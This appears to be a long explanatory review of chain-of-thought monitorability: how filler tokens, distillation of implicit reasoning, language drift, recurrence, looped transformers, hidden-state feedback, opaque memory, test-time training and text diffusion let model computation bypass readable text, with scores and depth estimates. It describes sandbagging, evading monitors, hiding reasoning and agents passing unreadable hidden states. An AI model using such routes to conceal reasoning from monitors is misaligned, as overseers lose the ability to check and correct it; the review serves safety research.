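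Even 8 minutes would be more than the trend predicted for 2028. But the testers gave Astra an advantage over the older models, a new prompt that helped it answer without reasoning. On the individual benchmarks that gave a usable horizon, the median was only 2 to 3 minutes. The estimate with the imaginary tasks is about a minute and a half at 80 per cent reliability instead of 50. The raw scores are better evidence of a jump, because they don't depend on imaginary tasks. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks and gained 19.5 percentage points on average. But OpenAI reportedly built loops into part of Astra, so GPT-5.5 is the safer baseline for ordinary transformers.

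When the testers also added filler to the prompt, in the form of the numbers from 1 to 500, Astra's accuracy in competition mathematics rose by 12 points. Filler had mostly small effects on other tests, and Astra did worse with shorter filler on one test about scheming. The numbers contain no reasoning, so a monitor would learn nothing from them, but the network can use their positions for extra parallel computation.

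Depth seems to matter among ordinary transformers as well. Ward and colleagues' study also covered 35 open-weight models. Among these, the horizon doubled with each 4.2-fold increase in weights or 1.3-fold increase in layers. Taken literally, the second figure means a model with twice the layers would have about six times the horizon. But both figures describe the same models, and developers who add layers usually make them wider too and often train the model on more or better data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of depth. A looped transformer would allow a cleaner test, because it can run its layers more times without adding weights.

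### Training a model to skip the steps

Developers can also train an ordinary transformer to do without steps it used to write. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) describes an early method. A teacher model solved problems in writing, and a second network learned to predict the teacher's hidden states from the question alone. A student model then used those predictions instead of written steps. With GPT-2 Small, this method got 97 per cent of answers right when multiplying two four-digit numbers, but only 10 per cent with two five-digit numbers.

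In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) found a simpler method that worked better. They first trained a model to write out every step. For 12 × 34, it wrote 48 + 360 and then 408. They then deleted the first several tokens of the working from the training examples, trained the model to produce the rest, and repeated this until only the answer remained.

The abrupt changes made training unstable, so the researchers added two fixes. After each removal, they reset the optimiser, the part of the training software that uses past corrections to set the size of the next ones. They also occasionally deleted a few tokens ahead of schedule, so that the model trained on slightly shorter chains before it had to rely on them.

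With this method, GPT-2 Small multiplied nine-digit numbers with 99 per cent accuracy without writing out any steps. The same model trained directly on the answers got none right. The full working takes 246 tokens, and leaving it out made the model 11 times as fast.

The result is less alarming than it sounds, because the model writes its answer one digit at a time, lowest digit first. This spreads the work over 19 passes, each of which can use the digits already written. Multiplication also splits easily into parts that a network can compute in parallel. With eleven-digit numbers, the model couldn't do all the steps without writing any out. When it wrote out some of them, it still reached more than 70 per cent accuracy at four times the speed of the full chain.

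Deng and colleagues also tried the method on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, solved 38 per cent of the problems after direct training, 51 per cent after training with the method and 68 per cent with written steps. Phi-3, a smaller model, gained only 3 points over direct training, from 28 to 31 per cent, far below the 74 per cent it reached with written steps.

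Since then, larger models have beaten these scores when testers simply forbade them to write out steps. Without written steps, GPT-5.5 scored 84 per cent on GSM1k, a newer set of problems in the same style, which is well above Mistral's score even with them. To cut costs, a developer could apply the same kind of training to a strong model and remove written steps wherever it could manage without them. A monitor would then lose reasoning that the model had written out mostly without needing to. Where the network lacked the depth to do the steps internally, the model would either keep writing them or get more answers wrong.

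### When the words stay but the language shifts

Reinforcement learning can make a chain of thought harder to read without removing it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese open-weight model, is an early example. Its developers applied reinforcement learning without first showing the model worked solutions to imitate. The model got much better at mathematics and coding, but its reasoning mixed languages and became hard to read. They first trained the next version, DeepSeek-R1, on a small set of examples and then applied reinforcement learning in several stages.

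*Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) studies this drift across languages under the same kind of reinforcement learning, which compares several attempts at each problem. As training went on, the chains of thought moved back towards the language that dominated pretraining, and performance in languages with little training data fell sharply. So the drift can lead to another readable language instead of gibberish. When a model moves from a less common language into English, its reasoning becomes harder for its user to follow but perhaps easier for an English-speaking safety team.

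Other changes are harder to undo by translation. Davies and Bearman cite Schoen and colleagues, who saw leading reasoning models depart from standard English and use words in ways that seem unnatural to human readers. Penalising odd wording is risky because it could hide a problem without fixing it, as happened in OpenAI's experiment with GPT-4o as a monitor.

### Scoring the text that remains

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposed two scores from 0 to 4 to track such changes. One is the legibility score that Davies and Bearman want developers to publish. The other, coverage, measures whether the text contains all the reasoning the user would need to reach the same answer. An encoded chain of thought can have poor legibility but full coverage if an expert who decodes it finds every step. A clear paragraph that skips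 the hard part has good legibility but poor coverage.

They applied the scores only to problems they considered hard enough to require written reasoning, because on easy ones the text may be a justification added after the fact. They also counted only correct answers, so that they wouldn't mistake a model's confusion for hidden reasoning. Wrong turns didn't lower the score as long as the necessary steps were there. They used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to do the grading.

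To check the grader, the researchers deliberately damaged good chains of thought. They encoded some, rewrote others in an invented language or with nonsensical words, and cut paragraphs or important steps from the rest. Damaging the language lowered legibility from nearly 100 per cent of the maximum to between 0 and 50 per cent. Removing steps lowered coverage, but the remaining text often stayed legible.

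They then graded five reasoning models on difficult questions in science, mathematics and abstract puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek-R1 all scored above 99 per cent for legibility, and Qwen3 235B scored 97 per cent. Coverage ranged from 95 per cent for Qwen3 to 99 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of GPT-OSS's chains left out the derivation or never mentioned the final solution. Results were similar with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader. These results also fit a more general finding that models have difficulty concealing reasoning they need to write out.

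These scores come from 2025, and the hard problems they rely on no longer suit the newest models. One of the test sets was GPQA Diamond, on which GPT-5.5 now gets 64 per cent right with no written reasoning and Astra gets 89 per cent. A clear and complete solution from such a model may no longer show how it reached its answer to one of these questions. Developers who want to keep using the scores will need harder problems as the no-CoT horizon grows.

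The language rule can also mislead, because Emmons and colleagues give a chain a legibility score of 0 if it is in a different language from the question, even if an AI monitor could read it easily. They chose this rule to measure what the user can understand, and they describe the result as a lower bound on monitorability in general.

Neither score measures whether the model used what it wrote. To test that, researchers have to change the text. Davies and Bearman describe altering or removing a step and checking whether performance drops. If it doesn't, the model probably did that work elsewhere. Another test is to reword the chain while keeping its apparent meaning. If performance drops, the exact wording may have carried information that an ordinary reader would miss. Anthropic ran hint tests in 2025 to detect a third problem, reasoning that justifies an answer the model reached for other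 reasons. No single test catches all three problems, and no leading developer publishes results for the full set of tests.

The most direct approach is to measure how much bad behaviour a monitor catches. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, compares three monitors. One reads the task and the chain of thought, one reads the task and the model's actions, and one reads everything. The report scores each by its recall, the share of bad behaviour it catches. For example, if the monitor that reads everything catches 90 cases in 100 and the actions monitor catches 60, the chain of thought has added 30 percentage points. OpenAI runs the tests both under normal conditions and with the model under pressure to evade the monitor.

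How much a monitor gains from reading the chain of thought depends on the type of misbehaviour. According to OpenAI, highly destructive actions would mostly be incriminating enough on their own. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test or a piece of safety research, looks like a lack of skill unless the monitor can see the reasoning. It may also take little planning, so a three-minute horizon could be more than enough.

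OpenAI reports a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability for Astra. Google DeepMind also says Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its past models, though it still finds the text legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns, particularly about its most powerful models, the Mythos class. According to Davies and Bearman, no developer has confirmed using latent reasoning, which takes place in hidden states instead of text, in a leading model. Some of the decline may therefore be unrelated to a new architecture. Outsiders can't easily tell, because developers use different tests and rarely share raw chains of thought or details of their designs. Davies and Bearman recommend giving qualified outside evaluators access to this information.

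## Which kinds of recurrence let reasoning bypass the text?

Engineers call very different designs "recurrent". Some add only a little to the reasoning a model can do between written tokens, while others let it take millions of steps that never appear in the text.

The differences are easier to see on a grid with a column for each token, in order from left to right, and a row for each layer, with the first at the bottom. In an ordinary transformer, information moves up, or up and to the right, and returns to the bottom only as a written token. Depending on the design, recurrence also lets information move along a row, back down the same column, from the top of one column to the bottom of the next, or into a memory that outlasts the text.

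Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out how opaque serial depth grows in several of these designs. In an ordinary transformer, it grows as O(L(log T + log D)), where L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens and D the size of the hidden state. The O notation omits constant factors. The 60-layer model from the earlier example, which has a depth of 5,160 steps under Redwood Research's rules, can serve as a baseline for the other designs.

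### Along the sequence

Recurrent neural networks, the usual networks for text before the transformer, keep a hidden state and update it after every token:

sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ),

where xₜ is the new token and sₜ the updated state. In the rotation puzzle, the state could hold the running result, and the network would never need to write it down.

On the grid, the path can move right along a row or up to the next layer, but never back down. It has at most T moves right and L moves up, so its depth is O((L + T) log D). For a network with the example model's dimensions, that is (60 + 131,072) × 13, or about 1.7 million steps before constant factors. Text length now matters far more than the number of layers. Writing readable tokens doesn't interrupt this path, because the network passes its state forward alongside them.

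Mamba and DeltaNet, two newer designs, also keep a state and usually update it one token at a time. They look just as deep on the grid, but their updates can be regrouped. Suppose that one token's update triples a number in Mamba's state and adds 2, and the next token's update doubles the number and adds 5. Together, they multiply it by 6 and add 9, and the network can work this out before it knows the number. In general,

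a₂(a₁s + b₁) + b₂ = (a₂a₁)s + (a₂b₁ + b₂).

A circuit can combine all neighbouring pairs of updates at once, then pairs of those pairs, and so process 131,072 tokens in 17 rounds. This works because the multipliers and added terms within a layer don't depend on that layer's state. Older recurrent networks apply a nonlinear function to the state at every token, and two such updates don't generally combine into another simple one.

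The software normally runs the updates in sequence, but depth is measured on the shallowest equivalent circuit. By a rough count, each round takes two steps, which gives Mamba 34. If the rest of the layer stayed the same, those 34 steps would replace the 17 that attention takes to sum over the text, and the layer's depth would rise from 86 to 103.

DeltaNet's state is a matrix that links keys to values. For each token, the layer looks up the value stored under a key and partly replaces it:

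Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ,

where S is the state, I the identity matrix, k the key, v the new value and β the strength of the replacement. Each update still multiplies the old state by something and adds something, so regrouping works here too. But a round now has to multiply matrices. With keys of length 128, that takes about 8 steps, so 17 rounds take about 136 and the layer's depth reaches roughly 205. Sheffield and colleagues class both designs as moderate increases, with DeltaNet's somewhat larger.

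Regrouping also lets developers train these models on all the tokens of a text in parallel, which they can't do with older recurrent networks. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, argue that any model that allows this parallel training is limited in how it can update its state. They note that models with simple linear updates can't express more than an ordinary transformer can.

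DeltaNet can partly escape this limit. Its basic update can keep or shrink parts of the state. If developers also let the update reverse their sign, the network can express things that an ordinary transformer can't, and it still trains in parallel. Such an update can swap two entries in the state, so one layer could follow the ball through a long shell game. The depth figure is still moderate, but the model can now keep track of things without writing them down.

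Many developers would rather mix the two kinds of layer than give up attention. Mozer and colleagues report that combining an improved DeltaNet with ordinary transformer blocks works better than either alone, both in theory and in practice. A hybrid's depth depends on the mix. If 45 of the example model's 60 layers used DeltaNet and 15 used attention, its depth by the rough count would be about 10,500 steps, twice the original.

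Kimi-K3 uses an unusual form of attention related to DeltaNet. Sheffield and colleagues consider its extra depth a concern for monitoring, but probably a smaller one than the same depth from stacked layers. This is plausibly because the extra steps all perform one restricted kind of update, while an extra layer can compute something new.

They also suggest letting each elementary operation take two 256-bit values instead of two 32-bit ones, which could fix the flaw in the measure that inflates DeepSeek-V4-Pro's figure. Two 256-bit values can hold all 16 numbers that a normalisation routine works on, so its many rounds would count as one step. But the larger operations could also include small learned parts of a network, so the analyst would have to treat the weights as inputs. A simpler fix is for a developer to leave such a routine out of the count and publish how little computation it does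 and how few learned weights it uses.

### Back through the same layers

A looped transformer sends the hidden state back down its own column and through the same layers again. Running the whole stack k times per token multiplies the depth by k. Looped twice, the example 60-layer model has a depth of 10,320, the same as an ordinary model with 120 such layers. If only 20 of its layers ran twice, the path would pass through 80 layers and the depth would be 6,880.

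Even one doubling matches several years of growth in ordinary transformers. Looping lengthens the path, but the path still has to end before the model can go on to the next token. The first pass on that token can't read what the last pass produced for the previous one. As Mozer and colleagues explain, a running result therefore moves up the stack as the text goes on and eventually runs out of layers.

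One published design for looped models includes an option that removes this limit. Storing separate keys and values for every pass takes a lot of memory, so the option reuses the space. Suppose a model makes ten passes but has only five slots per token. Pass 6 overwrites what pass 1 stored, and the next token's first pass then reads the result from pass 6. Each token can extend the path by about five passes this way, so 1,000 tokens allow a path of roughly 5,000 passes, even if the tokens are meaningless filler. Sheffield and colleagues note that this variant's depth grows in proportion to the number of tokens, so an analyst has to know both the number of loops and which stored results each pass can read.

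### From the last layer back to the first

Suppose a model processes a sentence saying that Fred took the day off, got out his fishing pole and drove to the bank. Its sixth layer might identify this as a river bank, but the first five layers can't use that result when they process later tokens. In an example from Mozer and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash first discussed footwear for a river bank, then wrote that Fred would very likely find a cash machine there.

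Some designs address this by feeding the last layer's hidden state back in as the next input. In Coconut, a method from Meta, the hidden state takes the place of a written token. The path can then go from the top of one column to the bottom of the next, so all the layers can work on the result again. The depth is O(L·T_cot(log T + log D)), where T_cot is the number of unwritten reasoning steps. After 1,000 such steps, the example model without loops has a depth of 5.16 million, 500 times that of the version looped twice.

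This bound assumes that nobody can read the intermediate hidden states. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether that is always true. If the states were embeddings learned in pretraining, an analyst could treat them as readable, and the depth would fall back to that of one pass. But they expect that states trained only to help solve hard problems will be uninterpretable.

A model can also feed back its hidden state while it writes ordinary text. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, combine the embedding of each new token with the last layer's hidden state from the previous step:

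input = W_H h ⊙ σ(W_G e).

Here h is the hidden state, e is the token's embedding, and W_H and W_G are learned matrices. The function σ turns each number into a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. The token therefore controls how much of each part of the hidden state's content gets through.

Wang and colleagues state that this adds no asymptotic depth when the model generates text, while Redwood considers such designs very deep. These claims seem to conflict because Wang and colleagues count all the steps taken to write the text, while Redwood counts only the steps along an uninterrupted opaque path. Both an ordinary transformer and theirs take O(TL) steps in total to write T tokens. Each token interrupts the opaque path in the ordinary model, but with feedback the path continues alongside the text. A chain of thought of 1,000 tokens could look the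 same from either version of the example model, even though the opaque depth would be 5,160 without feedback and 5.16 million with it.

The two research groups disagree about designs that feed back a blend of tokens. Such a model might pass on a mixture of 70 per cent of the embedding for "red" and 30 per cent of the one for "blue" instead of choosing one word. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count these blends as readable because they still consist of tokens and the training hasn't changed. A long series of blends could in theory represent an enormous number of lines of reasoning at once, but the group cites research in which only a few mattered in practice. Sheffield and colleagues count the blends as opaque because pretraining didn't include such inputs and they have no clear equivalent in natural language. For 1,000 blended steps, the example model would have a depth of about 5,000 under Brown-Cohen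 and colleagues' rule and about 5 million under Sheffield and colleagues' rule.

Invented tokens, which Redwood's rule also excludes, multiply the depth in the same way. Sheffield and colleagues considered an alternative that looks stricter, a limit on the number of bits passed between steps. This would be easier to check, but a private code would count as no more opaque than English.

### Through memory that outlasts the text

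An AI agent often calls a model many times and saves notes between calls. If the agent saves hidden states instead of text, a later call can read them, process them further and save the result for the next call.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that no bound in terms of L, T and D is possible here, because the stored state may already hold the results of any amount of earlier computation. An analyst could instead count model calls or memory writes, but they think the resulting bound would usually be too high to be reassuring. If the example model passed a hidden state through 500 calls in a row, the path would have about 2.6 million steps, even if each call wrote only a short answer.

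A loop through opaque memory can be much slower than one that runs at every token, so Sheffield and colleagues find it somewhat less concerning than Coconut, although they still count it in full. They discuss a looser definition that would ignore very slow loops, such as those that take one step per day or week.

Agents that send hidden states to one another create the same kind of path, and its depth depends on the longest chain from one agent to the next. But depth is a poor measure of the group's size. If a thousand deep recurrent agents exchanged hidden states instead of text, the longest path might hardly change, while the amount of connected, unreadable computation could grow a thousandfold. Sheffield and colleagues therefore suggest also tracking the total computation in any group of models that communicate without readable tokens. They warn that developers who already have deep recurrent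 models might find it very easy to connect them this way.

### Through the weights

In test-time training, a model updates its weights while it works on a task. It usually does this by backpropagation, which works back through the layers to find how each weight should change. The update can carry information from the last layer to the first without any text, because the first layer then processes later input with its new weights.

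Sheffield and colleagues count every such update as part of the opaque path because they can't rule out that a model will learn to store its reasoning in its weights. If the example model updated its weights after every 1,024 tokens, its longest text would contain 128 updates. The path would then have at least 128 × 5,160, or about 660,000 steps, plus those of the updates themselves. The researchers don't count ordinary training between tasks, even if it continues after release, because they treat it as a process outside the AI system.

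Sheffield and colleagues are less sure about the simplest method, dynamic evaluation, and say that a reasonable definition could exempt it. In this method, the model only adjusts itself to predict the text so far a little better. Developers don't train the model to make these adjustments useful for its later reasoning, so it may never learn to use them.

They would not exempt meta-learned versions such as TTT-E2E, in which an outer round of training adjusts the model so that its later weight updates will be as useful as possible. The training algorithm sends corrections back through many successive updates, so it directly rewards the model for storing helpful information in them. If updates are rare, this is still much less recurrence than feeding back a hidden state at every token.

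The boundary with DeltaNet is also blurred, because DeltaNet's update is mathematically a small training step that adjusts the state matrix so that a key retrieves its new value more accurately. DeltaNet differs in depth from methods that update the whole network, because its updates stay within one layer and can be regrouped, while an update to the whole network can carry results from the last layer back to the first.

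### Between drafts

The depth of a text diffusion model depends on what passes from one draft to the next. In models such as LLaDA and Dream, only tokens pass between drafts, so both groups count the depth of a single round, however many rounds there are.

Other diffusion models pass continuous numbers from one round to the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would generally still count these drafts as readable, because developers typically train each round on its own to imitate human text or its embeddings. If developers instead trained through several rounds at once, the early drafts could come to carry information that later rounds can use but people can't read. Sheffield and colleagues, by contrast, count any model as deep if it passes on noisy embeddings or keeps a second, hidden state alongside the words.

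*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google's DiffusionGemma starts with a passage of random tokens and revises it in rounds. In each round, the model makes a prediction for every position, keeps the tokens predicted with fairly high confidence and replaces the others with new random ones. For each position, it also passes a blend of token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities, to the next round.

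They calculated the depth both ways for a text of 256,000 tokens. If the blends and drafts are opaque, the upper bound is 608,016, or 28.6 times the bound of 21,235 for the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If they are readable, the upper bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times the Gemma bound. The 608,016 figure assumes the maximum of 48 rounds, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would make the figure about a third as large. Only the finished words go on to the next passage, so the opaque path doesn't keep growing as the text gets longer.

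Engels and colleagues tested whether the blends carried anything unreadable by cutting each one down to its eight most likely tokens, or to those with a probability of at least 3 per cent. The model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. The high-probability tokens mostly matched or resembled words that ended up at or near that position in the finished text. This is good evidence that the current model doesn't need to carry much hidden information between rounds. The researchers caution that different training, such as a large amount of reinforcement learning, could change that.

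Redwood's rule still classes DiffusionGemma as deep, because the rule doesn't take account of experiments on a finished model. Sheffield and colleagues welcome the experiments but doubt that such methods can fully replace a readable chain of thought, and expect them to work less well on larger models. They are also uneasy about their own lenient treatment of token-only diffusion, because a model that rewrites thousands of words at once may be much harder to follow than one that adds a word at a time. They considered limiting how much text a readable step may produce, since a sentence at a time would seem fine to them but 10,000 tokens would not.

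The figures for the example model below combine Redwood's formula with the rough counts above.

| Design | Route that avoids the text | Depth | Example model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | None beyond one pass | O(L(log T + log D)) | 5,160 |
| Mamba or DeltaNet layers | Along a row, in updates that can be regrouped | Moderately above a transformer's | About 6,200 or 12,300 |
| Older recurrent layers | Along a row, one token at a time | O((L + T) log D) | About 1.7 million, before constant factors |
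| Looped layers, separate storage for each pass | Back down the same column | One pass × number of loops | 10,320 with two loops |
| Hidden state fed back | From the last layer to the first | One pass × number of steps | 5.16 million after 1,000 steps |
| Persistent opaque memory | From one call to later ones | No bound in L, T and D | About 2.6 million after 500 linked calls |
| Test-time training | Through changed weights | Grows with the number of updates | At least 660,000 with 128 updates |
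| Text diffusion | From draft to draft | One round if drafts are readable; otherwise grows with the number of rounds | Not applicable; DiffusionGemma has 1.1 or 28.6 times Gemma 4's depth |

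## How do looped transformers work, and how many loops are worth running?

Looping lets a developer choose a model's depth separately from its size. Huginn, an experimental model from early 2025, has only eight layers but usually runs as if it had more than a hundred. Loopie, published in July 2026 with almost six times as many weights, runs each layer twice. Experiments done between the two suggest why the number of loops fell.

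### Inside Huginn

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, divide Huginn's layers into three groups. To produce a token, the model goes through these steps:

1. Two opening layers turn the text into hidden states, e. They run once.
2. The software fills a second set of hidden states, s₀, with random numbers.
3. A core of four layers takes in e and the current state and produces a new state. It does this r times.
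4. Two closing layers turn the final state into probabilities for the next token.

In symbols, with P for the opening layers, R for the core and C for the closing layers,

e = P(x), sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), p = C(sᵣ),

where x is the text and p the list of probabilities. The number of layers a token passes through is 2 + 4r + 2, so with 32 loops it is 132. By Redwood Research's rough formula, that gives an opaque depth of about 10,700 steps for a text of 4,096 tokens, twice that of the 60-layer example model.

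The core receives e again on every loop. It joins e and the current state, each a list of 5,280 numbers, end to end, and a learned matrix shrinks the result back to 5,280. Geiping and colleagues compare the process to gradient descent, a method that improves a trial solution in small steps and needs the problem data at each one. If the core received e only at the start, the repeated steps would not reliably settle on an answer. The random starting state is likewise meant to train the core to reach much the same result wherever it begins. When the researchers started the finished model from several different states, it followed similar paths.

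Training used a new random loop count for each small batch of text, with an average of 32. Most counts were below the average, but a few were much higher. To calculate the weight changes, the training algorithm worked back through only the last eight loops, so its memory use didn't grow with the loop count. The opening layers' weights were still updated with every batch, because those layers' output enters every loop.

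In *On Recent Results in LLM Latent Reasoning*, Arike (2025) expects this shortcut to limit hidden planning. The corrections never reach the early loops, so they can't reward a plan that begins there. This is reasonable, but eight loops of four layers make a path of 32 layers, and every loop uses the weights corrected through the last eight. Training still can't reward an early loop for saving information that becomes useful more than eight loops later. Arike adds that the researchers may have chosen the limit to save money, in which case a richer developer could raise it.

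### What the extra loops added

Huginn has 3.5 billion weights, 1.5 billion of them in the core. Geiping and colleagues trained it on about 800 billion tokens, with a large share of code and mathematics. These are its scores, in per cent, on four multiple-choice tests:

| Test | 4 loops | 8 loops | 16 loops | 32 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science, easier questions (ARC-Easy) | 57.2 | 66.1 | 68.4 | 69.9 |
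| School science, harder questions (ARC-Challenge) | 23.0 | 32.5 | 34.4 | 38.2 |
| Science facts (SciQ) | 84.8 | 91.5 | 93.6 | 93.5 |
| Academic and professional subjects (MMLU) | 23.3 | 24.9 | 29.2 | 31.4 |

Guessing would score 25 per cent on each of them. Most of the improvement on the easier tests comes by the eighth loop.

The largest gain was on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. Huginn solved none of them with one loop and 42 per cent with 32 under the more lenient of two marking rules. It reached 47 per cent with 64 loops, but for that test the researchers also averaged the weights from many late stages of training, which may account for some of the five-point gain.

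The zero is misleading too, because Huginn had hardly ever been trained with a single loop. A fairer comparison is with an otherwise identical model that ran the core only once throughout training. After 180 billion tokens each, that model solved 2 per cent of the problems and Huginn solved 10 per cent. This shows that the loops helped, but not that they were the best use of computing power, since Huginn had used many times more of it.

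In these GSM8K tests the model saw eight worked examples and wrote out its own working, so the loops added to the chain of thought rather than replacing it. In a comment on Arike's review, nostalgebraist argues that this may be the usual pattern, because a developer whose model can do more between tokens has no reason to make it write less, and can use both the extra computation and the written reasoning to attempt harder problems. Arike replies that, among models of similar ability, he would still prefer the one that can do least between tokens, because it has less room to form a deceptive plan out of sight.

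The number of useful loops also depends on the prompt. On ARC-Challenge, Huginn stopped improving after 8 to 12 loops when given only the question, after about 20 with one worked example, and after 32 with 25 to 50 examples. The software can therefore stop as soon as another loop barely changes the model's output probabilities. With that rule, the model scored 5.56 on a test of conversation, compared with 5.63 without it.

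### How a loop differs from a new layer

Like an extra layer, an extra loop gives the model another round of processing. But it adds no new weights, so the model has no more room to store what it learns in training.

The difference appears in Huginn's results on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science. OLMo-7B, an ordinary model with twice as many weights, answered 42.2 per cent of the questions correctly, and Huginn answered 38.2 per cent. When the researchers put a relevant fact in front of each question, the scores rose to 49.8 and 49.2 per cent. Huginn could use the facts about as well as the larger model but had memorised fewer of them. Geiping and colleagues therefore suggest combining loops with a mixture of experts, which adds a lot of storage but little processing. Loopie's developers later combined the two.

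For reasoning, depth seems to matter more than the number of separate weights. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) compares small looped models with ordinary ones of the same unrolled depth. According to *Tying the Loop* (2026), the earlier paper's main result is that k layers looped L times come close to kL separate layers on tasks that need a lot of reasoning. Six layers run four times would thus do about as well on these tasks as 24 separate layers, with a quarter of the weights. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* also proves that a looped model can in theory imitate a chain of thought by keeping in its hidden states what it would otherwise write.

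A looped model saves memory by storing fewer weights, but *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that the usual software offsets some of this saving by keeping separate keys and values for every loop. For a long text, 32 layers looped twice need as much memory for keys and values as 64 layers do, and they take as long to run. Huginn can reduce this memory by letting later loops overwrite what earlier ones stored, and its conversation score didn't fall when it kept only four slots per token. But unlike separate storage, overwriting lets an opaque path continue from one token to the next, which is worse for monitoring.

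*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) analyzes transformers whose number of layers grows with the logarithm of the text's length. In theory, such a transformer can do anything a finite-state machine can do, including the rotation puzzle, and can work out whether a chain of links connects two points in a network. If standard conjectures hold, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do either for texts of every length. The layers can be copies of one another, so a looped transformer can do both.

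The growth this requires is slow, since the base-2 logarithm of the length only doubles, from about 10 to about 20, when a text grows from a thousand tokens to a million. But a chain of thought with so few tokens adds little, because each written token carries forward the result from only one position, while each pass through the layers works at every position at once.

A model benefits from the theorem, however, only if it runs more loops as the text gets longer. One that always runs the same number of loops, whether two or 32, has a fixed depth and stays within TC⁰. It can handle longer problems than the same layers could in one pass, but when problems get long enough, it also has to write out intermediate steps.

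### Keeping the loops stable

Huginn's developers needed three attempts to train the model. In the first, each loop made the hidden states of different tokens more alike, until they were all the same. In the second, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous loop and did no better with 32 loops than with one. The third worked after they rescaled the states before and after each part of every layer and lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights.

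Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, traced one cause of such failures to the part of each loop that simply carries the old state forward. If the attention and other nonlinear operations are left out, a loop reduces to

hₜ₊₁ = Ahₜ + Be,

where h is the state, e the output of the opening layers, and A and B learned matrices. Suppose A multiplies some part of the state by 1.1. After 32 loops, that part is 21 times as large. If A multiplies it by 0.9, only 3 per cent of the original value remains, while B keeps supplying fresh information about the text. In the runs that failed, the largest factor had reached 1 or more. In the runs that succeeded, it stayed below 1.

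The Parcae design keeps every factor between 0 and 1. It trained successfully at all five learning rates tested, whereas a plain looped model did so only at the lowest rate and one with Huginn's rescaling only at the lowest two.

Looping can also make weight updates change the output too much. In an ordinary 84-layer model, each layer gets its own update and applies it once. When 12 layers run seven times, each layer gets the sum of seven updates, and all seven loops apply that sum. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculate in *DeepLoop* that if the updates all push in the same direction, a training step can change the output up to seven times as much as it would in the 84-layer model. They therefore shrink each layer's contribution relative to the state that bypasses it, by an amount that depends on the total number of layer passes.

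*Loop-μP* (2026) gives a similar rule. Contributions from separate layers partly cancel out, so when a model is made N times deeper, developers can scale each contribution by 1/√N. Contributions from repeated layers add up, so N loops require a factor of 1/N. With 16 loops, the factor is 1/16 instead of 1/4. Developers can then find good training settings on a model without loops, which takes less compute, and reuse them with loops.

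These fixes matter more as the number of loops rises. In *Simply Stabilizing the Loop via Fully Looped Transformer* (2026), a plain looped model's average test score fell from 41.7 with three loops to 37.3 with six, and the model broke down completely with nine. A stabilised version kept improving and reached 43.4 with nine loops, but that is only 1.7 points above the plain model's score with three.

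### Loops or weights for the same money

Running a whole model N times per token takes about N times the computation. So a developer who has enough computation for four loops could instead train a model with about four times the weights. Many of the good results for looped models come from comparisons with ordinary models that have the same number of weights, rather than with larger models that use the same amount of computation.

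Ouro, a pair of models from 2025 with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights, runs four loops and performs well against larger ordinary models. In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that the larger Ouro should be compared with an ordinary model of about 10.4 billion weights, four times its own size. By the same reasoning, they compare Huginn with a model of 112 billion weights, but this is too harsh because only 1.5 billion of Huginn's weights are in the loop. Geiping and colleagues estimate that running Huginn at 32 loops or more takes as much compute as running a model with up to 50 billion weights. Its training compute was closer to that of a 32-billion-weight model.

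The *DeepLoop* experiments allow a direct check, although they weren't designed for it. *DeepLoop* trained a model with 12 layers and another with 24 wider layers on the same 50 billion tokens, with different numbers of loops. The figures below are the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

| Loops | 12 layers | 24 wider layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.863 | 2.626 |
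| 3 | 2.792 | 2.563 |
| 5 | 2.768 | 2.544 |
| 7 | 2.751 | 2.528 |

In each column, every increase in loops helps, but by less each time. The larger model without loops easily beats the smaller one with seven, using about half the computation per token. The researchers ran each setting only once, but this gap is much larger than the differences they were studying.

Prairie and colleagues studied how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between more loops and more training text, using models with 140 and 370 million weights. The best number of loops rose with the computation budget, and for the smaller model it went from 2 at the lowest budget to 10 at a budget 64 times as large. From a rule fitted to their results, they estimated that ten times the computation is best spent on about 2.5 times the loops and 6 times the text. At the largest budget, the smaller model scored 16.2 with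 loops and 15.0 without them on a broad set of tests. At the lowest budget, it did slightly better without loops.

So ten loops can be worthwhile, but only for a developer who can't make the model bigger, perhaps because it has to fit on a phone. The same caveat applies to Parcae's best-known result, in which a looped model with 770 million weights nearly matched an ordinary one with 1.3 billion. The looped model runs the middle third of its layers eight times, so by a rough count it needs twice as much computation per token as the larger model.

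Comparisons with models that have separate layers at the same unrolled depth are closer, because both models then do about the same amount of computation. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) describes looped models that stored 40 to 56 per cent as many weights as an ordinary model and still had a slightly lower loss, by 0.005 to 0.039. But the looped models also used a new way of passing results between layers, which the ordinary models didn't have, so looping may not fully explain the result.

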